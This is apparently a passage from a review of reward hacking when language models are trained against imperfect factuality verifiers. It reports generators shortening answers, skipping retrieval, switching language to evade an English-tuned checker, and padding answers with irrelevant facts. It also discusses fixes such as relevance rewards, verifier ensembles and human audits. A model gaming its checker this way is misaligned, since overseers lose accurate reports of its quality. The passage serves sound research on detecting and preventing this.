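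*Helping or Herding?* (2023) found that a similar reward made news summaries shorter and less specific, with fewer numbers. This makes sense, since a summary can't get a number wrong if it leaves it out. Copying sentences from the document is also safe under a support reward, because a document supports its own sentences. The same study found more copying in another summarisation task, but the reward there came from human preferences rather than entailment.

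Ji, Kwak and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Medical Checker Trainable?*, compared several verifiers, which they call checkers, as rewards for a medical question-answering system. The generator, Qwen2.5-7B, searched medical texts before answering. The checker labelled each claim in the answer, and the labels adjusted a base reward for matching a reference answer:

Reward = base × (1 + φ) + format penalty

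Here each claim's score is the checker's confidence multiplied by +1 for entailment, 0 for neutral or −1.5 for contradiction, and φ is the average score over all claims. If the confidence is 0.9 for every claim, an answer with a single entailed claim has a φ of 0.9. An answer with six entailed and two contradicted claims has a φ of only 0.34, although it contains six times as many supported claims.

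The generator exploited this when GPT-4o-mini was the checker. Its answers averaged 130 characters, compared with 394 under a checker that gave almost no signal. A penalty for short answers raised the average to 216, but the generator then stopped searching in 98 percent of cases and answered from memory. A small bonus for searching fixed that but lowered the average to 141. When the researchers limited the number of searches and checks, the generator switched to Chinese, apparently because the checker's prompt was designed for English. Instructing it to answer in English stopped this.

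Meditron-3-8B, a medical language model, was the checker that gave almost no signal. It labelled at least 97 percent of claims neutral, so φ was close to zero whatever the generator wrote. Yet a version of Meditron trained on entailment labels was 81.2 percent accurate on an entailment test. A classifier built on PubMedBERT, a small biomedical language model, was 84.1 percent accurate on a similar test and gave a much more varied signal. Benchmark accuracy was therefore a poor predictor of how useful a checker's score would be in training.

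The evidence that the small classifier was a better reward is weaker. Answer quality was measured with BERTScore, which compares the meaning of each answer with that of an answer written by physicians. Training with the classifier led to a score of 0.600, compared with 0.591 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.538 for the untrained generator. But training with Meditron, whose verdicts contributed almost nothing, led to 0.599, so nearly all of the improvement came from other parts of the system, such as the rewards for matching the reference and using the right format. Each result also comes from a single training run.

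Similarity to the physicians' answers is a measure independent of the checkers, but it doesn't test factuality. Ji and colleagues measured support with GPT-4o-mini, which was also one of the rewards, and they had no human evaluation. They report the support rate after training with the small classifier as 54.0 percent in one table and 80.1 percent in another. The rate for GPT-4o-mini was 86.1 percent, so the difference between the two checkers would be small if the second figure is correct. They did not see the same sequence of shortcuts with the classifier, but the behaviours they tracked would not show whether answers copied more from the retrieved passages.

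### Rewarding detail and relevance

If a precision score encourages short answers, an obvious remedy is to reward detail too. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, tested this on Llama-3.1-8B. A separate 70-billion-parameter Llama model, well above the small range, extracted the claims from each answer and checked them against Google results. With T claims in total, of which F are supported:

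Reward = F / (T + 1) + λ × ln(1 + F) + μ × relevance

The first term rewards precision and the second rewards detail. Relevance is 1 if a language model rates the answer above a reference model's answer, and 0 otherwise. λ and μ weight the last two terms. In the results below, the win rate is how often GPT-4o rated the trained model's answer above the original model's.

| Rewards used | Claims supported (%) | Supported claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer | Win rate (%) |
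|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.0 | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0 |
| Precision | 69.7 | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5 |
| Precision and detail | 74.5 | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9 |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1 | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4 |
| All three, λ = 0.01 | 67.1 | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8 |
| All three, λ = 0.1 | 67.0 | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7 |

Chen and colleagues warn that rewarding precision alone leads to shorter, less detailed answers, but in this comparison it increased the number of supported claims. This may be because the precision formula includes a 1 in the denominator, which penalizes very short answers. An answer with one correct claim scores only 0.5, while one with 49 correct claims scores 0.98, both without errors.

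The detail reward raised both factual measures but made the answers less helpful, because the model added true statements that had little to do with the question. When one early version was asked who Leon Wildes was, it said he was an immigration attorney and then listed facts about immigration law, which a perfect verifier would have passed. The relevance reward brought the win rate back above 50 percent and lowered precision by less than two points.

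The final evaluation used different models for extracting and checking claims, which is some evidence that the generator hadn't merely adapted to one verifier. But the method was the same, and the two verifiers could share weaknesses. Chen and colleagues did no human evaluation because they considered it too expensive.

### Better, retrained and multiple verifiers

A stronger verifier should leave fewer mistakes for a model to exploit. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested this with rubrics, or lists of criteria for a good answer. On medical questions, a stronger verifier reduced the decline in overall quality from 2.26 to 0.95 points. Quality still declined because the rubrics left out some aspects of it, such as conciseness. The best result was on science questions, where judges who didn't use the rubric preferred the trained model's answers to the original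 model's only 37.6 percent of the time.

Retraining the verifier on the generator's latest outputs addresses the verifier's mistakes more directly. People would label outputs that the current verifier had passed, and the false ones would become new negative examples. ANLI applies a similar idea to entailment data, using adversarial examples. One round of retraining may not be enough if the generator keeps changing. In the medical experiment, a new shortcut appeared after each repair to the reward, though the researchers changed the reward and prompt rather than retraining the checker.

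*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* recommends measuring the verifier's error rates again whenever the generator changes, even without retraining. Godbole and Jia found that error rates measured on one generator's text gave poor corrections for other generators, which supports this recommendation.

Using several verifiers helps if they make different mistakes. Suppose three verifiers each pass a false answer with probability 0.2, independently of one another. With only one of them, the chance that at least one of ten independent false answers passes is 89 percent. Requiring a majority to pass an answer cuts this to 67 percent, and requiring all three cuts it to 8 percent. But requiring all three also rejects more correct answers. If each verifier independently passes 80 percent of correct answers, all three will pass only 51 percent.

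If the verifiers share all their mistakes, neither rule helps. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* warns that a majority vote can even do harm when language models are used as judges. If each judge would accept a misleading answer 60 percent of the time, a majority of three judges would accept it 65 percent of the time, and a majority of nine 73 percent. In *Helping or Herding?*, combining several reward models improved results only slightly when the reward was entailment.

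### Human audits

People can check a sample of the outputs that passed the verifier. The sample has to be drawn after selection or training, because ordinary outputs wouldn't show the effect of either. If auditors check 200 randomly chosen passing answers and find 30 false ones, about 15 percent of all passing answers are false, give or take about 5 points. Auditors should also record how much correct and relevant information each answer contains. Otherwise, a generator that had learned to write one safe sentence would appear successful.

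Chen and colleagues cite an estimate of $4 for a person to verify one long response. They trained on about 4,000 prompts with four responses each, so checking every response would have cost about $64,000, while checking a sample of 200 would cost $800. People could therefore audit a training run at a reasonable price but couldn't easily supply all of its rewards.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a study of training with imperfect verifiers, uses a small artificial task to show the kind of error an audit has to detect. A model replaces each of six digits with a pair of digits according to a given rule. The verifier checks only the last pair, so it never rejects a correct answer, but it gives the same reward to an answer whose first five pairs are wrong. With four possible pairs, a random guess has a 1 in 4 chance of passing the verifier and a 1 in 4,096 chance of being entirely correct.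 Because the correct answers are known, the researchers can measure reward and correctness separately and test whether audits can correct the training.
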